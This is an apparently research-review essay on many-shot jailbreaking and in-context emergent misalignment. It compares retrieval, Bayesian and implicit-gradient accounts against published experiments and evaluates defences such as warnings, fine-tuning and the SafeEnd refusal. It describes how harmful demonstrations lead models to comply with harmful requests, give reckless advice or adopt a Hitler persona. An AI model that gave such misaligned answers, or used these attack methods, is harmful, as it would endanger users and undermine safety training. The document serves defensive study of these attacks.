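This is also the average of the n real flips and two imaginary ones, one heads and one tails. An attention head could compute it by giving each flip a weight of 1 and giving the start token, whose value is halfway between heads and tails, a weight of 2. It would be averaging stored answers and doing Bayesian inference at the same time.

Chlon and colleagues' comparisons are consistent with this. After four examples of the four-symbol task, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions, averaged over orders, were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian answer than to a plain average of the examples (the observed frequencies). But they were barely closer to the Bayesian answer than to an average that included one imaginary example of each symbol. The comparisons therefore rule out the plain average but neither of the two accounts.

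The choice between two tasks is different, because there the Bayesian log odds keep growing, while an average eventually levels off. In the earlier example of dilution by the start token, the demonstrations together had a share of N/(N + 20) of the attention. If later layers add ten times this share to the log odds, then

log odds = b + 10N/(N + 20)

This formula also gives an S-shaped curve. But the demonstrations can never add more than 10 to the log odds, so a low enough prior stops the attack completely:

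| Prior on the harmful pattern | Bayesian, α = 0 | Bayesian, α = ½ | Lookup with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 examples | 99 | 45 |
| 0.0001 | 13 | 177 | 233 |
| 0.00001 | 17 | 276 | never |

The numbers are invented, but experiments could detect the difference. Strong steering against a persona should keep the curve below 50% however many demonstrations follow if there is a ceiling, but only delay the crossover if there isn't. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, long prompts brought persona-matching answers close to their maximum at every steering strength in the range where the formula applied, which counts against a low ceiling in those models. Gao and Gao's finding that extra matching examples mostly share a fixed amount of attention supports a low ceiling, though it comes from invented labels and much shorter prompts.

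The Bayesian formulas treat every demonstration as equally informative, whereas a lookup gives more weight to those that resemble the query. On Claude 2.0, demonstrations about discrimination did not produce harmful answers about deception. A lookup explains this directly, but a Bayesian model needs narrower patterns, such as "complies with requests about discrimination", which researchers should specify before seeing the results.

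Small transformers show that attention can do this kind of inference. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes networks whose predictions matched exact Bayesian ones to within a fraction of a bit. Disabling one particular head in the first layer did far more damage than disabling any other, while many later heads were partly interchangeable. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026), small networks learned to approximate a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the evidence is under two hypotheses. They had to learn a similarity measure to do this, since their accuracy fell from 78.3% to 49.6%, the level of guessing, when the query and key matrices stayed fixed during training.

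In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) looked for both processes in Llama-3.1-8B. They arranged 16 words in a grid or a ring and gave the model long sequences in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. The model had to continue with a valid neighbour, which it could do by inferring the whole arrangement or by copying what had followed the same word earlier. Andy Arditi had argued in March 2026 that induction heads fully explain the sudden improvement seen on such tasks.

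Kowalyshyn and colleagues extended Bigelow and colleagues' formula so that more complex arrangements could have lower priors. The fitted prior was lower for the grid, which has 24 connections, than for the ring, which has 16. When sequences from both arrangements were mixed equally, the model's activations represented each arrangement in a separate set of directions. Adding a single "grid minus ring" vector moved predictions 45% of the way from one arrangement to the other. Kowalyshyn and colleagues concluded that inference and copying operate in parallel.

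Their strongest evidence against pure copying is less decisive than it looks. They took late-layer activations from a grid prompt and inserted them into a ring prompt, and the model then favoured grid neighbours that had never appeared together in the ring prompt. But the grid prompt was 1,400 tokens long and would have contained most of those pairs. Induction heads could already have copied the right neighbours into the activations by the late layers, so inserting the activations would have brought those neighbours into the ring prompt.

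## When harmful examples affect unrelated questions

If an example's influence depends on its similarity to the query, harmful examples on one subject should have little effect on questions about another, but only if the attention head can attend to something other than the examples, such as the start token. A head that attends only to the examples divides all its attention among them, even when none of them resembles the query.

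Suppose the start token has a score of 3, each demonstration on the query's subject scores 2, and each demonstration on another subject scores −2. The demonstrations' combined share of the attention is then:

| Demonstrations | Same subject | Different subject |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 5% |
| 128 | 98% | 46% |

Matching eight related demonstrations would take about 437 unrelated ones. A retrieval account can therefore allow some transfer between subjects, but transfer should be weak when the prompt is short. Mixing several subjects should help only if it brings in examples closer to the query.

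### Narrow and diverse demonstrations

Anil and colleagues tested this on Claude 2.0 with requests about deception. The attack failed when every demonstration was about discrimination. When the demonstrations came from all the categories except deception, it worked about as well as with demonstrations about deception. For most other target categories, leaving out the target category weakened the attack, but its success rate still rose with more demonstrations. A separate part of the team also found that diverse prompts mattered on HarmBench.

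Retrieval by similarity easily explains why the narrow prompt failed and why mismatched prompts were usually weaker. It can also explain why the diverse prompt succeeded, if some of its examples were close to the query. For instance, a request about illegal goods may involve forged papers, which makes it closer to deception than most requests about discrimination are. If a few close examples caused most of the transfer, removing them should stop it, and a prompt made up entirely of similar examples should work better than a diverse one. Anil and colleagues did not report testing either prediction.

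On the latent-task account, the variety of harmful examples matters separately from their number. Suppose a model gives a prior probability of 99% to an assistant that refuses every harmful request, 0.9% to one that complies only with requests about discrimination, and 0.1% to one that complies with everything. Compliant answers about discrimination count against the assistant that always refuses, but they fit the other two equally well. However many of these answers the prompt contains, the odds between those two stay at 9 to 1, so the model would comply with a request about deception at most 10% of the time. Examples from several categories also count against the assistant that complies only with requests about discrimination, which leaves only the one that complies with everything.

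The experiment fits this reasoning well, but it provides limited evidence about diversity because discrimination was the only narrow category tested. That category may also be unusual. Anil and colleagues print sample questions in which the discrimination question is a request for an argument, answered with an essay, while those from other categories are requests for instructions, answered with numbered steps. The narrow prompt may have failed because its answers had the wrong form. A better test would vary only the number of subjects, keeping the number of demonstrations and their similarity to the query fixed.

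Kim and colleagues found that prompts mixing harmful subjects had no consistent advantage over prompts about a single one. They suggest that their results may differ from Anil and colleagues' because they took their examples from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues generated theirs with a model that had no harmlessness training. The instruction to weaken refusals in Kim and colleagues' prompts could also have hidden an effect of mixing subjects.

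### Emergent misalignment without training

In a jailbreak, the final question is itself harmful. A stricter test of transfer uses harmless final questions on unrelated subjects.

This kind of transfer first appeared in fine-tuning, where it is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original case, in which models fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment.

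In-context emergent misalignment is emergent misalignment without training. Harmful demonstrations on one narrow subject lead to bad answers on unrelated questions. Afonin and colleagues showed that this occurs. Their explanation, as summarised in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is a conflict between safety and following the context. In support of this, Afonin and colleagues found that instructions to prioritise the context strengthened the effect.

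Liu and colleagues measured the effect mainly in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt contained eight examples of an assistant giving reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 test questions. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Across ten sets of examples, 30.6% of answers were misaligned after financial advice and 32.3% after sports advice. In a related experiment, the model gave no misaligned answers in 256 attempts without examples.

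Of the 64 test questions, 29 were about money, health, physical risk or crime. From the published figures, the rates on those questions work out at about 33% in both cases, compared with 28.6% and 31.4% on the other 35. If similarity of subject controlled the effect, this gap would be much larger. In one example, the model told a person who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off all contact with friends and family at home.

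Many models did not show the effect. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after financial examples, and Kimi K2.5 gave them 1.6% of the time. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but Liu and colleagues collected only 32 answers per condition from these three, so the true rate could be as high as about 11%. The Qwen and Mistral models with public weights mostly refused to follow the reckless pattern or became incoherent, even with 128 examples.

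More examples did not make the effect stronger in Gemini:

| Financial examples | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 40.6% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 27.4% | 9.4% | 7.8% |

Many-shot jailbreaking of Claude 2.0 followed the opposite pattern. Neither averaging nor simple Bayesian updating predicts a decline. Gemini refused more often as the prompts grew, so long runs of reckless advice may have made the pattern easier to recognise as unsafe. But this experiment used only one set of examples, and Liu and colleagues caution that the mix of examples or the prompt length could also explain the decline.

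The result also complicates the conclusion about diversity. Eight examples on one narrow subject affected Gemini's answers to questions about philosophy and creative writing, while demonstrations about discrimination did not even affect Claude 2.0's responses to requests about deception. The two experiments used different models, but they also used different tasks. A model doesn't have to overcome a tendency to refuse in order to give reckless advice on a harmless question, as it does when answering a harmful request.

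### The same text as behaviour or as evidence

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the harmful answers fixed and changed how the prompt presented them. In one version, they were demonstrations, with each user's question followed by the assistant's answer. In the other, they appeared word for word as excerpts from documents for the model to consult. Both versions ended with the same test question.

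Presenting the answers as documents instead of demonstrations reduced misalignment from 30.6% to 0.6% for finance and from 32.3% to 0.8% for sports. Misalignment was lower with documents in all ten sets of examples, and the 95% confidence intervals for the reduction were 20 to 41 percentage points for finance and 22 to 42 for sports. To check the automated judge, two people rated 320 answers without knowing which version had produced them. By their final labels, the misalignment rate was 31.3% with financial demonstrations and 0% with documents. The gap also appeared with 35 new questions and four different prompt formats.

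A defender of similarity has an obvious reply. The documents left out the original users' questions, so a head looking for questions like the current one had nothing to match. Liu and colleagues' next experiment makes this reply hard to sustain. They presented one set of eight financial answers in eight ways and collected 128 responses to each:

| Presentation of the harmful answers | Misaligned responses |
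|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents without a header | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as third-party cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's responses | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in that style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in that style | 68.0% |

Restoring the question-and-answer format had almost no effect when the pairs carried a label with an instruction not to treat them as a pattern to follow. Documents had the largest effect when the prompt included an instruction to continue in their style.

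The effect depended on both harmful content and a request to continue it. Liu and colleagues wrote safe versions of the advice that matched the harmful versions in length to within two words. On the 35 unrelated questions, harmful documents with the request produced misaligned answers 54.3% of the time for both subjects, while safe documents with the same request produced none.

Even close similarity had little effect without such a cue. In another experiment, a search system found eight relevant documents for each question about finance or sports, and Gemini answered with those documents in its prompt. About a quarter of the finance documents and nearly half of the sports documents were harmful. When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, 1.0% of the finance answers and 2.6% of the sports answers were unsafe. When the prompt included an instruction to follow the documents' behaviour,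 the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%. Both prompts used the same documents for the same questions, so similarity can't explain the difference.

An account based on textual similarity therefore needs a gate, which determines whether the model uses the answers it finds. A simple version is

log odds of a misaligned answer = b + gR

where b is the model's starting tendency, R is the signal from the retrieved answers, and g is between 0 and 1. With b = −5 and R = 4.2, an open gate (g = 1) gives a rate of 31% and a closed one (g = 0) gives 0.7%. These values come close to the measured rates, but only because they were chosen to. The lookup supplies the content, while the gate accounts for almost all of the difference between the two versions. To predict anything, the account would have to say in advance which prompts open the gate.

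The latent-task account explains more of the pattern without an added assumption. Reckless advice in a document is evidence about the document's author, but only weak evidence about the assistant. Liu and colleagues also placed the harmful answers in real earlier turns, as the assistant's own replies. Under this account, those replies should be strong evidence about the assistant's character and lead to more misaligned answers. But without a request to continue, at most 4.8% of answers from either Gemini or Grok were misaligned. The models apparently respond differently to a record of what the assistant said than to a pattern they should extend.

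Who appeared to have produced the text also mattered in one of the two models. Liu and colleagues compared the assistant's earlier turns with the outputs of a software tool, adding a request to continue in both cases:

| Model and subject | Assistant's earlier turns | Tool outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 52.4% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 35.2% | 1.0% |
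| Grok 4.1, sports | 19.0% | 1.9% |

The difference in Grok is large but not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If it is real, the gate would need different settings for different models as well as for different prompts.

Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following could explain the results when the prompt explicitly asked the model to continue the pattern, since continuing harmful behaviour is itself harmful, unlike continuing safe behaviour. That explanation works less well for the plain demonstrations, which contained no such instruction, so the model had to infer from the format that it should continue the pattern.

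### Effects without harmful answers

Kim and colleagues found that long prompts can weaken refusals even when they contain no harmful answers and don't show an assistant complying with harmful requests. Retrieval explanations of jailbreaking usually depend on the prompt containing at least one of these. A lookup can't copy or average harmful answers that are not in the prompt, so some of the loss of safety must have another cause.

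Refusal may depend on signals that become weaker or less reliable in long contexts. Kim and colleagues did not identify a mechanism, but they suggest studying attention weights and hidden states to find one.

A few individually harmless examples can also lower a model's alignment on other questions, and prompt length can't explain this effect. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions and answers containing biographical facts about Adolf Hitler. Each fact was harmless on its own, such as a birthplace near the German border, and the prompt never gave his name. Llama 3.3 70B began to identify as Hitler after about six facts and almost always did so after 15. Its average alignment score on 38 other questions fell from about 91 to 74 out of 100.

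The prompt contained no harmful answers here either, and facts about music or daily habits have little in common with questions about ethics. The latent-task account explains the result well. Together, the facts identify a person the model knows from training, and the model uses that knowledge to answer the unrelated questions. The probability that the model adopted the identity followed an S-shaped curve, as in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments with personas.

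The account also explains some failures. Berczi and colleagues tried three other sets of examples, about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, all from an earlier study of fine-tuning. None had much effect, even with up to 90 examples. The researchers suggest that these examples don't point to a familiar character, which is plausible, but they gave this explanation after seeing the results. A stronger test would be to rate how well each set identifies a known character and then use the ratings to predict which sets will work.

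Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used similar prompts for 15 historical characters. With these prompts, the model's internal activations represented false claims that the character would have believed as less false than other false claims. As a control, they mixed facts from different characters, which kept the style and format of the prompt but removed the coherent identity. Neither the mixed facts nor neutral facts of the same length reproduced the effect, so a similar format is not enough to produce it.

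Retrieval does better on another of Berczi and colleagues' experiments. They put tags around the facts about Hitler and mixed them with an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. Llama almost always adopted the Hitler persona when the final question had tags, but stayed closer to the ordinary assistant when it didn't. Swapping the tags reversed the result. Retrieval predicts this directly, because a tagged question resembles the tagged examples. A Bayesian model can explain it only by treating "Hitler when there are tags" as a separate task. But retrieval only selects which examples to use, and doesn't explain how facts about birthplace and music lead to different views on ethics.

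### Retrieval by abstract similarity

A defender of the retrieval account can reply that the model compares abstract features instead of subjects or words. A question about money and a question about loneliness both ask for advice. If the earlier answers were reckless, the model could retrieve recklessness and apply it to the new question. The demonstrations in a jailbreak could also match a new request because each demonstration shows an assistant complying with a harmful request.

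The simplest version of this reply, that only compliance matters, fails because the demonstrations about discrimination all showed compliance but did not transfer to deception. The account must therefore give some weight to subject as well, but subject made almost no difference in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A defender could give subject different weights for Claude 2.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but choosing those weights after seeing the results would make the account compatible with almost any outcome.

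The reply can be tested if similarity is measured independently of the behaviour it has to explain. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) did this for fine-tuning in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They recorded a model's internal activations for test questions before training it on harmful data, and calculated how far each question was from the average of the training data. After training, the model tended to give more harmful answers to questions closer to that average. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased.

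The result shows that internal similarity can predict how far harmful behaviour spreads, although fine-tuning is not retrieval, since the examples are no longer in the prompt. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that fine-tuning on well-behaved data caused misalignment when a question from another context had an internal representation similar to that of the training data.

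Li and colleagues then put eight harmful answers in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on harmful data. The average correlation was now +0.43 over four models, so more distant questions tended to receive more harmful answers. This does not clearly refute retrieval by abstract similarity, because the distances were apparently still measured to the insecure code used in the fine-tuning experiments, rather than to the demonstrations, which answered eight general questions. Repeating the analysis with distances to the demonstrations would test the account directly, and a correlation near or above zero would count strongly against it.

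Researchers would also have to specify which abstract feature they mean, and studies of fine-tuning disagree about whether there is a single "bad persona". Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found an internal feature for a toxic persona that could predict whether a model would become misaligned. Nadaf found a small set of directions for a reckless persona, shared across four unrelated subjects before any harmful training. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the model before fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

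Nadaf also spread a fixed amount of bad training data over four subjects. This produced more broad misalignment than the combined separate effects or the variety of the data alone could explain. The result resembles Anil and colleagues' finding that diverse demonstrations transfer better, but their experiment lacked this kind of controlled comparison. However, all of Nadaf's measurements come from one 14-billion-parameter model, and removing the directions also stopped it from learning the narrow behaviour.

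Other results suggest that the persona is less uniform. Li and colleagues compared the internal directions associated with misalignment after training on different data. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 in one model, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The directions for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, also question whether the persona is consistent.

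Features found in fine-tuned models may not explain how examples in a prompt affect a model. Sturgeon and colleagues found that personas from in-context examples changed what models said but hardly changed their internal representation of truth, whereas emergent misalignment from fine-tuning changed both. Berczi and colleagues describe their in-context personas as largely role-play, in which the models often infer that the user wants them to adopt a character.

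Researchers can measure a persona directly while a model reads examples. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) represents each persona as a vector and expresses a model's hidden state as a mixture of these vectors. Each vector's weight estimates how strongly the model favors adopting that persona. The study applied this method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the layer where the correct persona stood out most. To test abstract retrieval fairly, researchers would have to choose the layer and vectors using one set of prompts and predict answers on another.

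A feature that predicts behaviour may not cause it. In the open model gpt-oss-20B, Liu and colleagues found an internal direction that distinguished prompts combining harmful content with a request to continue it. A direction derived from financial prompts also worked for sports prompts. Subtracting the direction reduced the share of misaligned answers from 20.3% to between 12.5% and 18.8%, but this effect was no clearer than that of random directions. Adding it did not increase misalignment.

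The framing experiment offers the most direct way to refute the abstract version. Researchers could take a feature such as recklessness, fix its definition using other prompts, and measure how similar the test question is to the harmful answers when those answers appear as demonstrations and when they appear as documents. If the similarity is the same in both cases, it can't explain a gap of 30 percentage points. If the similarity is lower for documents, retrieval remains possible, but the model must have distinguished behaviour to continue from information to consult before the lookup, and the account would have to explain how.

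## Countermeasures as tests of the explanations

A defence based on an explanation of many-shot jailbreaking tests that explanation more severely than a fitted curve does, because researchers have to design the defence before they know whether it works. But the defence can still work for a reason they did not intend. For example, researchers who believe that harmful examples act like fine-tuning might add a refusal to the prompt to reverse the effect. If the attack then fails, the reason could instead be that the model tends to imitate the last answer it has read.

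### Training that raised the intercept

Anil and colleagues tracked the attack's power law during supervised fine-tuning and during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its answers. Both kinds of training raised the intercept, so harmful answers became less likely when the prompt contained few examples. But they did not reduce the slope, and adding examples still made harmful answers more likely.

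How much a higher intercept protects a model depends on the slope. If we ignore the floor, raising C by 10% multiplies the number of demonstrations an attacker needs by 1.1^(1/α), which is 1.2 when α is ½ and 6.7 when α is 0.05. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept may be enough to protect a model with a limited context window. They add that an attacker can lower the intercept again by combining many-shot jailbreaking with another jailbreak.

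They then trained the model on the attack itself. The supervised training prompts contained up to ten demonstrations, some harmful and some harmless, and were always followed by a harmless answer. In tests with up to 30 demonstrations, this training raised the intercept for harmful answers but left the slope largely unchanged. Reinforcement learning on attacks of up to ten demonstrations, using a smaller Claude 2.0 model, had the same effect.

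The toy model of attention partly predicts this, because its exponent stays the same if training changes only the later layers. But if such training lowers the success rate that the attack approaches, it should also raise the floor, K, and Anil and colleagues saw no significant change in K.

The higher intercept fits the latent-task account, in which safety training lowers the prior on compliance, so the attack needs more examples to succeed. But if only the prior changed, the curves from before and after training should have met once the examples had established the harmful pattern. They stayed roughly parallel, at least over the lengths tested. The implicit-gradient account also allows for a safer starting point, but it gives no prediction for the slope unless its proponents specify how large a step each example causes.

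### Refusals and warnings in the prompt

Anil and colleagues also tried two defences that leave the model unchanged. One put 20 harmful questions, each answered with a refusal, before the attack. The other put a paragraph before the attack to warn that the question might be a trick, and a one-sentence reminder after it. With 205 harmful demonstrations, the refusals reduced the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%, while the warning and reminder reduced it to 2%.

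Anil and colleagues say in the main text that these rates are for deception, but an appendix describes 256 questions from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right. In the main experiment, 205 demonstrations succeeded 73% of the time for deception and 59% on average across the four categories.

All the accounts can explain the weak effect of the refusals. In an average with equal weights, 20 refusals among 225 examples get 9% of the weight. If success falls in proportion, it drops from 61% to 56%. In simple Bayesian updating, if each refusal cancels one harmful example, 185 harmful examples remain. Interpolating between the success rates at 128 and 205 demonstrations suggests a drop of about three points, to 58%. The measured rate is 54%, but with 256 questions its standard error is about three points, which is too large to distinguish between these predictions. The implicit-gradient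 account also predicts a small effect, because 20 updates towards refusing come before 205 towards complying.

The warning's success is harder to explain as a lookup, because the warning contained no answer to copy or average, yet it worked far better than 20 demonstrated refusals. On the latent-task account, a direct statement about how to behave could be much stronger evidence than an example. That is plausible, especially for a model trained to follow instructions, but nobody had predicted how strong the effect would be.

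Position is a serious confound because part of the warning came after the attacker's question, while all the refusals came before the attack. The warning may have worked because it was a warning or because part of it came last in the prompt. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test a warning placed only at the start and refusals placed at the end.

### Training that flattened the slope

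Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 prompts, including attacks that ended with an appropriate answer, ordinary conversations and number sequences to continue. They combined this with input cleaning, which removes the special markers for user and assistant turns from whatever the user submits. An attacker then has to invent substitute markers, so half of the training attacks contained invented ones.

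They measured slopes on three sets of harmful requests and one set of insults:

| Test set | Cleaning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, second set | −0.003 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Harmful requests, third set | −0.007 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

A negative slope means that more demonstrations make the harmful answer more likely. Fine-tuning brought the slope to zero or above on three of the four sets. On the first set, the exception, harmful answers still became more likely as demonstrations accumulated, but Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would need about 256 demonstrations to start working, roughly four times as many as fit in the model's context window. In the insults test with 48 demonstrations, two language models judged 97% and 100% of the fine-tuned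 model's answers appropriate, up from 3% and 4% before fine-tuning. Cleaning alone did not change the slope for insults.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the flatter slope to the invented markers in their training data. Without these markers, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. Prompt length could also explain the slope, since a model may learn to resist attacks of the lengths it has seen and remain vulnerable to longer ones. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with at least eight demonstrations, often more than 40, and tested no more than 48. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten and tested up to 30. The two studies also used different models, so only a test of both training ranges on the same model could settle the question.

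Ackerman and Panickssery fit straight lines, which have no floor, so the flatter slopes may also reflect a higher floor. A higher floor is just as good for a defender, and Anil and colleagues list it as one of two ways to stop the attack at any length.

Anil and colleagues had warned that if jailbreaking uses the same circuits as ordinary in-context learning, blocking one might damage the other. But the fine-tuned model was as good as the original at learning a rule about odd and even counts from up to 64 examples. So, at least on this task, training can stop a model from continuing harmful patterns without making it worse at learning harmless ones. This result is more consistent with a gate that determines which patterns the model continues than with a general weakening of lookup.

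Before settling on fine-tuning, Ackerman and Panickssery tried adding vectors to the model's activations to mark which text came from the user and which from the assistant. The vectors either had too little effect or disrupted normal in-context learning along with the attack. This is some evidence that the attack and normal in-context learning share circuits, though a badly chosen vector could disrupt both even if their circuits were separate.

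### One refusal after the query

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a refusal after the attacker's final question, a position that Anil and colleagues had not tested. Their defence, SafeEnd, adds one fixed exchange in which a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant declines. The model then writes its answer.

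SafeEnd's designers based it on the implicit-gradient account, starting from an observation about the model's internal vectors. They plotted the vector at the last token of a prompt in two dimensions, using axes fitted to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A harmful request preceded by one harmful demonstration lay among the other harmful requests. It moved progressively towards the harmless ones with 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations, and lay entirely on their side with 16. This happened in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

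Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as fine-tuning that happens as the model processes the prompt. But any process that makes a model treat a harmful request as acceptable could move this vector in the same way. Chen and colleagues also did not measure the drift with harmless demonstrations of the same length, which matters because Kim and colleagues found that long prompts can weaken refusals by themselves. The number of demonstrations doubled at each step, so equal increases in drift would mean that later demonstrations each contributed less.

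The defence itself worked very well. These are the attacks' success rates on HarmBench, as judged by a safety classifier:

| Model | Many-shot, no defence | Many-shot, SafeEnd | Crescendo, no defence | Crescendo, SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 77.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 48.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 57.0% | 0% |

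The Crescendo attack starts with innocent questions and escalates over several turns. SafeEnd also reduced the success rate of another multi-turn attack, X-teaming, to zero on all four models. In a separate test on four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, many-shot jailbreaking with up to 256 harmful demonstrations succeeded at most 4.2% of the time against any model.

The paper gives inconsistent prompt lengths for the undefended models. It labels the main results as coming from 32 demonstrations, but elsewhere reports that Llama reached 63.5% at 64 demonstrations and that Qwen rose from 22.0% at 32 to 39.5%. The main results may therefore show each model's highest rate, which makes the size of the improvement at 32 demonstrations uncertain, but not its direction.

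### Does context act like fine-tuning?

The theory behind SafeEnd has two parts. The first comes from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, who proved that a model's response to a prompt is identical to its response without the examples after a particular change to its weights. Let A(x) be the output of an attention layer for the query alone, A(C, x) its output when the examples C come first, and W the first weight matrix of the perceptron that follows. The change is

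ΔW = W[A(C, x) − A(x)]A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying (W + ΔW) by A(x) gives W·A(C, x), because A(x)ᵀA(x) cancels the denominator. For example, let W be the identity matrix, A(x) = (1, 0) and A(C, x) = (1, 1). Then ΔW has a 1 in its lower-left corner and zeros elsewhere, and W + ΔW maps (1, 0) to (1, 1).

In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025), Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues extended the result to current architectures. They removed the prompt from Gemma 3 models, changed the weights instead, and obtained nearly identical predictions, but they had to compute new weights for every token the model generated. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise derives a separate change for each position in the text. Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, produces one set of weights that the model uses for every position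 and every question.

The identity also holds for any prompt, including meaningless text, and for a network with random weights. It therefore can't show that harmful examples move the weights in the direction that training on those examples would. Dherin and colleagues are clear about this limit. They point out that any weight change G is a gradient step for some loss, since we can simply define the loss as

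L(W) = −trace(GᵀW)/h

where h is the step size. The gradient of this loss is −G/h, so one step adds exactly G. We have chosen the loss to fit the change, and it need not have anything to do with predicting harmful answers. Dherin and colleagues derive a real training step only for a simplified attention layer with specially chosen weights. They also compared the weight changes with fine-tuning in transformers trained on linear functions, and found that the two followed each other closely, but this is a long way from a chat model reading harmful requests.

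In the second part of the theory, Chen and colleagues try to supply the missing direction. They write Z(x; θ) for the query's internal vector in a model with weights θ, and Lᵢ for the loss on the i-th harmful answer. After a small training step of size η, a first-order expansion gives

Z(x; θ − (η/N)Σ∇Lᵢ) ≈ Z(x; θ) − (η/N)Σ∇Z·∇Lᵢ

This correctly describes what fine-tuning on N harmful answers does to the vector. But Chen and colleagues *define* the vector produced by the prompt as the left-hand side, which assumes that the prompt acts like fine-tuning, so the expansion can't prove that it does.

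The formula also fits the drift poorly. It divides by N, so it gives the average effect of the demonstrations, which should be about the same for 16 similar examples as for one. The step size η would have to grow with N to produce the observed drift. But the first-order expansion assumes that the total change is small, so it becomes less reliable as η grows. A change that moves a request from the refused side to the accepted side may be too large for the expansion to be accurate.

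Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the same 16 harmful examples, measuring how the query's vector moves, and comparing that direction with the drift caused by putting the examples in the prompt. Harmless examples of equal length would serve as the control. Chen and colleagues do not report this comparison or measure whether SafeEnd moves the vector back.

### Recency and imitation

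The position of the refusal made a large difference to SafeEnd. On Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues measured these success rates:

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| Among the earlier turns | 42.5% | 55.8% |
| After the query | 4.2% | 0% |

The first-order formula is a sum, so it doesn't predict that the refusal's position matters, although updates applied one after another could depend on order. Chen and colleagues argue that one refusal outweighs many harmful examples because safety training has made its gradient unusually large. They didn't measure the gradients, and a large gradient alone would have made the refusal effective at the start of the prompt too.

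Recency explains the pattern more simply. In Liu's experiment, one correct demonstration just before the query overrode seven wrong ones, but the refusal in SafeEnd had to overcome more. To take 90% of the weight in an average against 32 equally similar demonstrations, the refusal would need a positional bonus of ln 288, or about 5.7. A bonus that large is possible, but nobody had measured one beforehand.

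The refusal also came between the attacker's question and the model's answer, so something other than recency may have helped. The harmful question was no longer the latest one in the conversation, and the model may have treated it as already dealt with. Placing the refusal immediately before the harmful question, or a harmless exchange after that question, would have tested this. If the harmless exchange had worked equally well, the content of the refusal would hardly matter.

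With SafeEnd, Llama evidently imitated the refusal in the last answer only when the request was harmful. Its refusal rate rose only from 9.0% to 9.2% on one set of harmless requests and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another, and its score on school mathematics fell from 78.1% to 77.8%. Word-for-word imitation of the last answer is too simple an explanation, because it would make the model refuse everything.

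Retrieval by similarity explains this selectivity because a harmful request resembles the harmful question in the added exchange more than a mathematics problem does. The latent-task account can also explain it, because the exchange shows an assistant that refuses dangerous requests, and such an assistant would still do mathematics. Simple Bayesian updating cannot explain the size of the effect unless one refusal counts as far stronger evidence than one harmful example.

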